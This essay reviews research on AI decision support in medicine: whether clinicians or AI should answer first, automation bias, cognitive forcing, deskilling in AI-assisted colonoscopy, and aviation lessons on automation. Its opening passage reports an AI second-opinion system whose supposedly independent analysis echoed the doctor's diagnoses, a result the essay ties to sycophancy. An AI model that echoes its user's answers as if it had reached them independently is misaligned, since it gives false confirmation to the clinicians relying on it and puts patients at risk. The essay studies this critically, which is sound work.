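The AI's supposedly independent analysis in step 3 shifted towards the doctor's. The researchers compared 29 sets of doctors' first answers with AI analyses of the same cases, made with and without access to those answers. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of cases with the doctor's answers and 24% without them.

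The instruction to analyse the case first therefore did not work reliably. A language model generates text from everything in its input, which already included the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues connect the result to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Developers can reinforce this tendency when they train a model on people's ratings of its replies.

This is a serious fault in a second opinion. A doctor who has missed the diagnosis and then finds all three of their own suggestions on the AI's list will probably take this as confirmation, although the AI may only be repeating them. The fault also complicates the comparison between the two orders, because the AI-second group received less independent advice as well as receiving it later. If AI-first really is better for the final diagnosis and next steps, this difference in independence may be part of the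 reason.

Developers could prevent the problem by running the model on the case alone, saving that analysis, and only then giving it the doctor's answers for the synthesis. A hospital can check whether a product does this by submitting the same case twice, once with a deliberately wrong answer attached, and comparing the results. It would need to repeat the test several times because the system in this trial sometimes gave different diagnoses for identical input.

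### What a first answer protects and what it costs

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied the same choice with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI's flags together with the X-rays, while the other recorded provisional findings before the flags appeared.

Radiologists who saw the AI's flags immediately were more likely to agree with them, whether the flags were right or wrong, than those who answered first. On the findings with the most dependable reference answers, accuracy when the AI was wrong was 62% for those who saw the flags immediately and 66% for those who answered first. When the AI was right, accuracy was 96% and 94%, respectively. These differences are small relative to their margins of error, and they roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the flags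 immediately and 90% for those who answered first, while the AI alone reached 94%.

Answering first did not take noticeably longer, since both groups averaged just over three minutes an image, but it led participants to disregard good advice. Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional findings, or about 5% of those the AI disagreed with. They were also less inclined to want a colleague's opinion when they and the AI disagreed.

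The doctors in the Everett trial were much more willing to change their minds than the radiologists were. Fourteen of the 43 in the second-opinion group asked the system no questions, yet all 14 still changed part of their answers. One plausible reason is that the doctors read a written critique of each diagnosis, while the radiologists saw a red triangle and a percentage.

But a persuasive critique can lead a clinician to abandon a correct answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. 46 physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

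In cases where the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, physicians who thought that none of the sources supported CORA kept their answer 23 times out of 25. Those who thought that at least one source supported CORA kept theirs only 8 times out of 23. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because the researchers did not assign them at random, and a physician who was already wavering may have read the sources more generously. Even so, committing to an answer first gave little protection against wrong advice that seemed to have evidence behind it.

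Some anchoring also remains when experts answer first. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Their second estimates moved moderately towards the AI's, and further under time pressure.

### Cognitive forcing

Making a person answer before seeing advice is one form of cognitive forcing, which is any step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Doctors used such steps long before AI, including checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", a deliberate pause to reconsider. Software can withhold the AI's advice until the clinician commits to an answer, show it only on request, or delay it.

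*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared all three versions in an online experiment with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, some went through one of the forcing steps, and some had no AI. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove.

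| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, forcing recovered nearly half of the performance people lost by following it, but they still did far worse than people with no AI. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference, which suggests that it also led people to reject some good suggestions. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second wait.

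People tended to trust and like the more protective designs less. The benefit was also greater, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Both findings matter for a hospital, where staff are busier than participants in an online study and have more reason to work around a step they dislike.

Forcing may also backfire. *Who Does What?*, a paper on language models' roles in decisions, notes that some researchers have found that forcing worsens automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A doctor who must type a diagnosis before every routine suggestion may soon enter one without thinking, just to reach the next screen.

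It therefore makes more sense to require a first answer from the clinician only for decisions where a mistake would be serious and the clinician has enough information to judge. These answers also record how well clinicians perform without the AI. Everett and colleagues used them for this purpose, and a hospital could do the same over several years to see whether its doctors' own judgement was getting worse, provided that the doctors took the first answer seriously.

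### Does the AI's reasoning help doctors catch its errors?

Showing doctors an AI's reasoning along with its answer might help them find the flaw when the answer is wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 US radiologists and 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification of each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought).

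The radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points above the group who saw only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors.

Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support that conclusion. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the diagnosis without the reasoning followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. Seeing the reasoning therefore did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. It looks protective only when compared with the list of five diagnoses, where radiologists followed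 a wrong top diagnosis in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it.

Part of the reasoning format's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The researchers still found an advantage after adjusting for whether the model was right, but no significant effect when they kept only the cases that all the formats got right or all got wrong.

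Another result suggests that the radiologists did not check the reasoning closely. When the AI's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if it contained mistakes. They may have recognised the right diagnosis and ignored the reasoning, which would be harmless. But a doctor who skims the reasoning in these cases will probably also skim it when the diagnosis is wrong.

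*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also concludes from earlier experiments that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to an AI's advice, without necessarily making them better at telling good advice from bad. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty, which is that the reasoning a model prints may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. A doctor who checks that the printed steps are medically sound still can't confirm that the model used them.

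### Would the AI do better alone?

The strongest objection to augmentation is that a doctor who uses an AI may do worse than the AI alone. If so, the doctor's review takes time and money and makes care worse.

Goh and colleagues' late-2023 trial made this objection hard to ignore. GPT-4 barely helped the doctors, but on its own it scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it (95% interval 2 to 30). The doctors had not been trained to use the model, and 14 of the 50 had tried it once or never. Everett and colleagues built their system in response. Doctors using it scored within a few points of the AI alone on the same cases, and the researchers credit the design, since the AI's own score had hardly changed. Their explanation is plausible, but their doctors also had more experience with chatbots, and nobody has randomly assigned doctors to the plain chatbot or the customised one.

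The pattern extends beyond medicine. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall was typical of tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The last result is a concern for doctors as models improve.

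The 2026 studies have not removed the objection. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. In a Harvard-led study from earlier in 2026, OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency-room triage scenarios, recommending tests, and managing cases (Tanner, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, 2026). Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so these results probably understate what an AI can now do alone.

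The CORA study shows where the loss arises. Its published counts imply the following breakdown of the physicians' 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA alone was right in 644 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians using it were right in 608, or 82.6%. They corrected 31 of its errors but failed to use 67 of its right answers, nearly always because they kept their own wrong answer. In the team-accuracy formula, both *c* and *r* were too low. The physicians switched from a correct answer to CORA's wrong one in only 17 decisions, so a hospital that only made doctors more sceptical would leave the larger part of the gap unaddressed.

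The same table contains the best argument for keeping the physicians involved. Their first answers were right in 48 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong. If they had always chosen the better of the two answers, they would have been right in 692 decisions, or 94%. Nobody can choose perfectly, and some of those first answers were presumably lucky guesses. But the physicians knew things that CORA did not, and they lacked a good way to tell whose answer to trust.

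Defenders of the doctor's role also point to how researchers choose and prepare the cases. Goh and colleagues selected six from a pool of 105, avoiding extremely rare cases and simple ones with few plausible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues likewise left out cases that their panel thought too easy or too hard. An AI's lead on such cases may not carry over to a clinic, where many cases are routine and a few are very unusual. Everett and colleagues add that language models are often trained on texts that include cases in this format, which may inflate their scores.

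In the Goh trial, the AI scored 92% working from a summary by a clinician who had already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the tests and selected the relevant facts. "AI alone" in these trials therefore means an AI working from a clinician's notes. At the bedside, somebody has to notice that the patient is breathless when walking to the door, or ask again about a medicine the patient forgot to mention. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight. An AI can also misread the facts it is given. In the Everett trial, it described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) as having a fever, and a doctor corrected it.

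This reply limits what the trials have established, but it doesn't show that doctors will always be needed for the same things. Models may become good at taking a history or choosing tests, and researchers can test that too. The reply also implies a different job for doctors than the one they had in these trials. If their main contribution is gathering and checking the facts, having them second-guess an AI's conclusions from those facts may waste their time.

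Everett and colleagues note that policies on human responsibility and agency will influence who goes first, however capable the AI becomes. Someone has to answer to the patient for a decision, and at present that is usually the doctor. But being responsible for a decision doesn't make the doctor's review of it accurate, and patients don't benefit from a review that makes errors more likely. Responsibility is a better argument for human-in-command than for a human in every loop, because the people in command can answer for the decision to give the AI a whole task, as Swedish breast screening has partly done.

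## Colonoscopy: whether doctors detect less when the AI is switched off

The doctors in the trials so far worked on written cases for about an hour, which is too short to show how months of using an AI affect a doctor's own ability. Colonoscopy is better suited to studying this because doctors perform it many times a week, clinics record what the doctors find, and the AI can be on for one patient and off for the next.

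During a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while checking the lining for polyps and removing them. The most important polyps to find are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over several years. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

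Polyp-detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one. EndoMind, a system from University Hospital Würzburg in Germany, was trained on more than 506,000 hand-annotated images. According to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*, EndoMind puts a blue rectangle on the screen after a median of 130 milliseconds, and 2.2% of its detections are false.

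Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, told GI & Hepatology News that doctors miss polyps either because they fail to notice one in view or because they have not cleaned the bowel wall and opened out its folds. The software helps only with the first problem, because it draws boxes around possible polyps and cannot mark what the camera does not show. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the boxes may notice fewer polyps when the software is switched off.

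### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

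The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They carried out 1,443 examinations without AI, 795 before AI was introduced and 648 after.

| Examinations without AI | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.01) |
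| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | +0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

The fall in adenomas per colonoscopy was not statistically significant. Detection of advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, did not change. But the study could have missed a serious loss, because the confidence interval for the change runs from a drop of about half the starting figure to a rise of about the same size.

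The detection rate fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. The published counts imply a drop from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre and from 21.7% to 20.9% at another. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance.

Women started much higher, so this doesn't show that they are more susceptible. Unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect called regression to the mean. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the two centres with the highest starting rates. It could explain why the best performers fell furthest, but not why the average for everyone fell, unless the whole group had an unusually good autumn.

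Bhuta thinks the study is "certainly a signal", but notes that it has fewer than 100 colonoscopies per doctor. He says his own detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in a sample that small.

### Why this is not a randomised comparison

The four centres in the study were taking part in a randomised trial called ACCEPT, but the study itself was not a randomised trial. After the software arrived, the processor automatically switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. Before then, every examination was done without AI, so patients could not be randomly assigned to it.

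The 6-point fall is a difference between that winter and the previous autumn. Randomising the dates made the winter's AI and non-AI days comparable with each other, but it did not make the winter comparable with the autumn. Sánchez therefore classes the study as a non-randomised before-and-after comparison. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear from the paper whether all the later patients examined without AI had been part of the randomisation.

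After the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients on days with AI and 22.4% of 648 patients on days without it. This is the comparison closest to a randomised one. The published counts give a difference of about 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.5 to 7.5, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Different patients, lower attention or lost skill

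Between the two periods, the share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45%, and sedation became more common. Budzyń and colleagues point out that both changes would normally raise the detection rate, which makes the fall more striking. But the later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would tend to lower the rate. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and only 15% of younger ones.

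After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). However, the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, so it treated a patient of 61 the same as one of 80. It also could do little to account for differences in why patients were examined, because the reason was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones.

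Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme midway through the study, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the waiting-list patients were less urgent cases with fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

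In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload might have tired the doctors. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic examinations. The doctors had stopped doing screening ones, so their total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did.

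The 25.3% rate on AI days is the strongest hint that something besides lost skill affected detection. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by a relative 20% or so. The same increase from 28.4% would give about 34%. Instead, doctors using the AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it in the autumn, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in the patients could explain why the rate was lower both with and without the AI. So could a general decline in how carefully the doctors looked, if the software only partly made up for it.

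If detection fell because the patients changed, the AI may have helped a little without harming the doctors' ability. But if it fell because the doctors became less skilled, the centres were worse off after buying the software, even when it was running.

If the doctors did change, lower attention is more plausible over three months than a loss of skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill that quickly, and thinks they might have changed their habits instead. Lower attention also has some experimental support. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over colonoscopy video when the software was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. A doctor whose attention has slipped can recover quickly once they have a reason to concentrate, without the relearning that a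 lost skill requires.

The study has no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera. Those times would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, since doctors find less when they hurry the inspection.

### The letters and the reply

*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published several letters about the study. In one, which has the same title as the paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the fall as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts. An endoscopist who no longer scans every frame for polyps might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or on judging which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff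 need when the AI is absent or wrong.

The Polish results show little sign that the doctors moved their effort to something useful, though the idea is reasonable. If they had, some other result should have improved, and none of those measured clearly did.

Levartovsky and Kopylov, of Sheba Medical Center in Israel, worry about what doctors learn to look for when they use the software. They too cite the eye-movement experiment, and add that people using the software more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. They also worry about sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, inconspicuous growths that can also lead to cancer. The Polish detection rate did not include these lesions.

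In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect might be larger for serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to spot. They also agreed with another correspondent, Kyle Lam, that less experienced doctors deserve separate study. They described their work as generating a hypothesis and said better studies must now determine "whether this effect is genuine". Budzyń and Romańczyk had been less cautious when they told GI & Hepatology News that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

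The reply repeats the paper's suggestion that randomised trials of the software may overstate its benefit. In most of these trials, the same doctors examine patients with and without the AI, so if using it makes them worse without it, the comparison group's results are artificially low. Zhou responds that this is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had been using AI.

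### Three years in Yokohama

A Japanese study found no such decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists at one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed the software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched patients on factors that affect detection, such as age and sex, which left 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

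The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running score that falls each time a doctor finds an adenoma and rises each time the doctor finds none. A score that keeps falling shows that the doctor is doing better than the acceptable rate. In a simple version with an acceptable rate of 25%, the score falls by 0.75 or rises by 0.25 after each examination. A doctor who finds adenomas in 15 of 50 examinations ends at −2.5, and one who finds them in 10 ends at +2.5.

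Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reported at a conference, in *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, how doctors performed in examinations without AI. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was introduced continued to improve, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. Over the whole study, the detection rate was 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without it.

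An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term AI use does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong because the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so the improvement might have happened anyway. The editorial acknowledges that the study took place at a single centre, included no beginners, and had some of the software's developers on its team. It also says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, but every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

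Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found that in the Japanese data, doctors detected more large adenomas and more invasive cancers without the AI than with it. Henry and East suggest that the AI's boxes draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones.

*Reply to Henry and East* reports 16 cancers with AI and 31 without, and 72 high-grade adenomas (those with the most abnormal cells) with AI and 79 without. The percentages in the exchange make the gaps look wider, apparently because they are shares of all growths found, and doctors found more growths with AI. The two groups had equal numbers of patients, so the counts are the fairer comparison, and they barely differ for high-grade adenomas. They do differ for cancers, but the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, and the reply argues that differences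 between the patients are a more likely explanation than doctors overlooking growths of that size. This is probably right, but it also means that the matching did not make the two groups fully comparable.

### What could reconcile the two studies

Doctors' starting ability doesn't explain why the Yokohama and Polish results differ. The strong detectors in Yokohama improved, while in Poland detection rates fell the most at the centres where they had been highest. Regular practice without AI doesn't explain the difference either, since doctors in both places alternated between working with and without it.

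Timing might explain the difference between the Polish and Japanese results. The Polish study compared the months just before and just after the software was introduced. The Japanese study tracked a trend over the following three years and could have missed a quick early drop. On the simple chart described above, a doctor whose rate fell from 40% to 33% in the first month and stayed there would still have a steadily falling line. Attention may also dip while the software is new and recover later. The Polish study would then have measured the dip, and the Japanese study mostly the period after it.

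A Norwegian trial helps to choose between these possibilities because it measured doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

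| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly better or worse after it was switched off than at the start. The last column still shows an apparent gain for the inexperienced doctors, but most of it disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, because those with the lowest starting rates performed few of the later examinations.

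This study provides better evidence than the Polish one on whether a loss lasts, but it doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 points. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which a less attentive doctor would be most likely to miss.

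Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo is an author of the Polish and Norwegian papers and of the Japanese conference abstract, so the disagreement is not between rival groups. Together, the three studies make a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors unlikely, at least over months of use. The fall in detection in the Polish study was probably due in large part to the change in patients, and perhaps also to some loss of attention. None of the studies shows what happens to doctors who use the software on every patient for ten years, or who learned colonoscopy with it.

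### Does the AI help in routine use?

Losing some unaided skill might be acceptable if doctors find many more adenomas with the AI on. Trials generally suggest that they do. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. But studies of ordinary practice have often found little or no benefit.

The largest test in ordinary practice comes from the US Veterans Health Administration (VA). Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 facilities randomly chosen to receive the detection software first with 97 that did not receive it. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of nearly 5 percentage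 points between the two changes.

This result largely answers the suggestion that the AI looks good because it is compared with doctors who lost skill by using it. The comparison doctors worked at facilities that had not received the software, so it is very unlikely to have weakened their skills. The figures also cover every colonoscopy at the facilities that had the software, including those in which the doctor left it off. While the software was available, its benefit therefore outweighed any skill those doctors lost.

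Doctors at every starting level detected more adenomas with the AI tool, including those who already found them in over 65% of patients, Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News (*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). He had expected doctors with lower detection rates to gain most. In a survey of 124 of the doctors, a quarter worried about relying on the software too much. The study did not test how doctors performed after losing access to it.

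*Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2026) reports a German trial of EndoMind that randomised patients at five practices and analysed 914 of them. The detection rate was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference of 1.6 points with an interval from −4.5 to 7.7. That interval includes both no benefit and the gain at the VA, so the trial does little to contradict the VA result. Lux and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 9-point improvement, and they estimate that confirming a difference as small as the one they saw would take more than 6,000 patients per group.

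All ten German doctors had more than ten years' experience. If the software really adds nothing for doctors like these, even a slight loss of unaided skill is reason enough not to use it. A hospital can find out whether the software helps by testing it with its own staff. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a system for three months, saw no improvement in detection (40.1% with it, 41.8% without), and did not keep it. The VA used its results and the survey to decide to buy the software for all its facilities. Both organisations were exercising command, and they had good local reasons for their opposite decisions.

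### Whether the extra adenomas prevent cancer

Finding more adenomas is worthwhile only if it prevents cancer. A large analysis of US health records by Muhammad Ali Butt and colleagues, described in GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection*, seems to show that it does. Of the patients examined in 2015–2019, 0.21% were diagnosed with cancer between 6 and 36 months after their colonoscopy, compared with 0.11% of those examined in 2022–2025. Each group had more than 1.5 million patients.

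But the analysis compares two eras, and many of the later patients may have had a colonoscopy without AI. Butt notes that quality programmes and guidelines were changing at the same time, and calls the result "a temporal association, and not causation". Butt presented the analysis in 2026, before anyone examined in 2025 could have been followed for 36 months. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the later group had less time for cancers to appear. The records also show adenomas in only 3.6% of the later patients, whereas clinics normally find them in a quarter to a half, so the records must be missing most adenomas. The analysis therefore offers very little support for accepting a loss of skill in exchange for fewer cancers.

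*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, reports that no randomised trial has shown that the software reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths. Many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny. In the German trial, 74% of the adenomas that doctors found with AI were under 6 millimetres, compared with 61% of those found without it. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, another 2026 trial, also found that the additional adenomas were mostly very small, and found no increase in advanced ones.

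Henry and East explain that a high detection rate probably predicts fewer cancers because it reflects careful inspection of the whole bowel. They add that software can raise the rate by pointing out tiny growths in plain view, without making the inspection more careful, and that this may weaken the link between the rate and cancer.

### When a loss would be worth accepting

Suppose, taking the American and Polish results at face value, that the AI raises the detection rate by 5 percentage points when it is on and that using it lowers the doctors' unaided rate by 6. If a clinic uses the AI for 900 of its 1,000 patients, it finds adenomas in 45 more of those patients than if it had never bought the software, and in 6 fewer of the other 100, a net gain of 39. The gain would fall to zero if the AI were on for about 55% of patients, and below that the clinic would find adenomas in fewer patients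 than without the software. The Polish centres had it on for 53% of their patients after the familiarisation period.

The break-even point is only an illustration, because these figures come from different countries and different patients. If the Norwegian result is right and detection doesn't fall when the AI is off, any real gain with it on is worthwhile. If the AI caused the whole fall in Poland, no amount of use would have made up for the loss there, because detection with the AI on was also below the earlier rate. The calculation also treats all adenomas as equal, but finding many more tiny ones while missing a few large ones would be worse for patients even if the total rose.

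Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, told the Science Media Centre that if a cyber-attack suddenly took AI away, doctors who were used to it might perform worse than they did before they had it. This risk is manageable for colonoscopy because most examinations can wait a few days.

A loss of skill could do more harm while the software is running. The endoscopist still has to open out the folds of the colon and notice what the software fails to mark, and at the VA the software did not improve the detection of serrated lesions. A trainee who has learned to look for the software's boxes may be poor at this without anyone realising. An editorial on the VA study warns that the software could become a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes it away, according to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*.

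## Keeping and testing unaided skill: proposals drawn from aviation

Airlines faced the problem of pilots losing skill to automation decades before hospitals faced it with doctors. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a 2026 article in npj Digital Medicine, Ong, Merle and colleagues propose that medicine copy some of what airlines learned. Three of the ten authors work in Lufthansa's flight safety department, and most of the others are in ophthalmology. The article is an argument from experience and presents no new data.

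Ong and colleagues mainly argue that clinicians should treat AI as a "digital copilot" instead of an autopilot. The clinician stays "pilot-in-command" and is responsible for the overall judgement, while the AI adds speed and consistency. They contrast this with passive oversight and with a human in the loop who approves outputs as a formality. They also want regulators to assess how well the clinician and the AI work together, not only the AI as a device.

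Comparing the software to a copilot is too generous, because a human copilot holds a licence and has to pass regular checks. Even an aircraft's automatic landing system has stated limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it outside them. Ong and colleagues concede that it is an open question whether engineers can build such limits into language models, which can sound just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

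### Why people who only monitor lose the skill they need

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. It deals mainly with industrial plants, where an operator watches an automatic process and takes over if something goes wrong.

Bainbridge notes that skills decay without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner. Yet operators take over when the process is already behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual.

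The argument applies to thinking as well as manual control. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. In current medical terms, the former operators risked deskilling and later generations risked never-skilling.

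Someone taking over from an automated system needs knowledge of the current situation as well as skill. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A doctor who had to take over twenty patients from a failed monitoring system would also need time to learn how they were doing.

Bainbridge points out that if a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator cannot reliably check those decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. A doctor has the same problem when reviewing diagnoses from an AI that is usually more accurate than the doctor.

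Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator where that was impossible. She added that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

### What command requires

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of guidelines for the US space agency NASA, starts from the pilot's responsibility. US regulations make the pilot in command ultimately responsible for the safety of a flight and give the pilot almost unlimited authority to ensure it. Billings takes this as an axiom and derives the other requirements from it:

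1. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, either by flying the aircraft or by directing the people and machines that do.
2. To be involved, the pilot must be informed about the state and progress of the flight.
3. The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail.
4. The automation must therefore be predictable, since a pilot can recognise a failure quickly only by knowing what normal behaviour looks like.

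Billings also wanted the automation to monitor the pilot, and each to know what the other was trying to do.

Many clinical tools would fail these tests. A nurse may have the authority to dismiss a sepsis alert but lack information about which readings triggered it. The chatbot in Everett and colleagues' trial sometimes gave different diagnoses for identical input, so it was not predictable in Billings's sense.

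Two accidents that Billings describes show how a safety device can weaken the habit it was meant to support. A Northwest jet at Detroit and a Delta jet at Dallas tried to take off in the wrong configuration. The crews had apparently not made the required check, and the alarm that should have warned them failed. Designers had intended such alarms as a backup, but crews had come to treat them as the main check because they had worked dependably for years. A doctor makes the same mistake by treating a missing alert as evidence that the patient is well.

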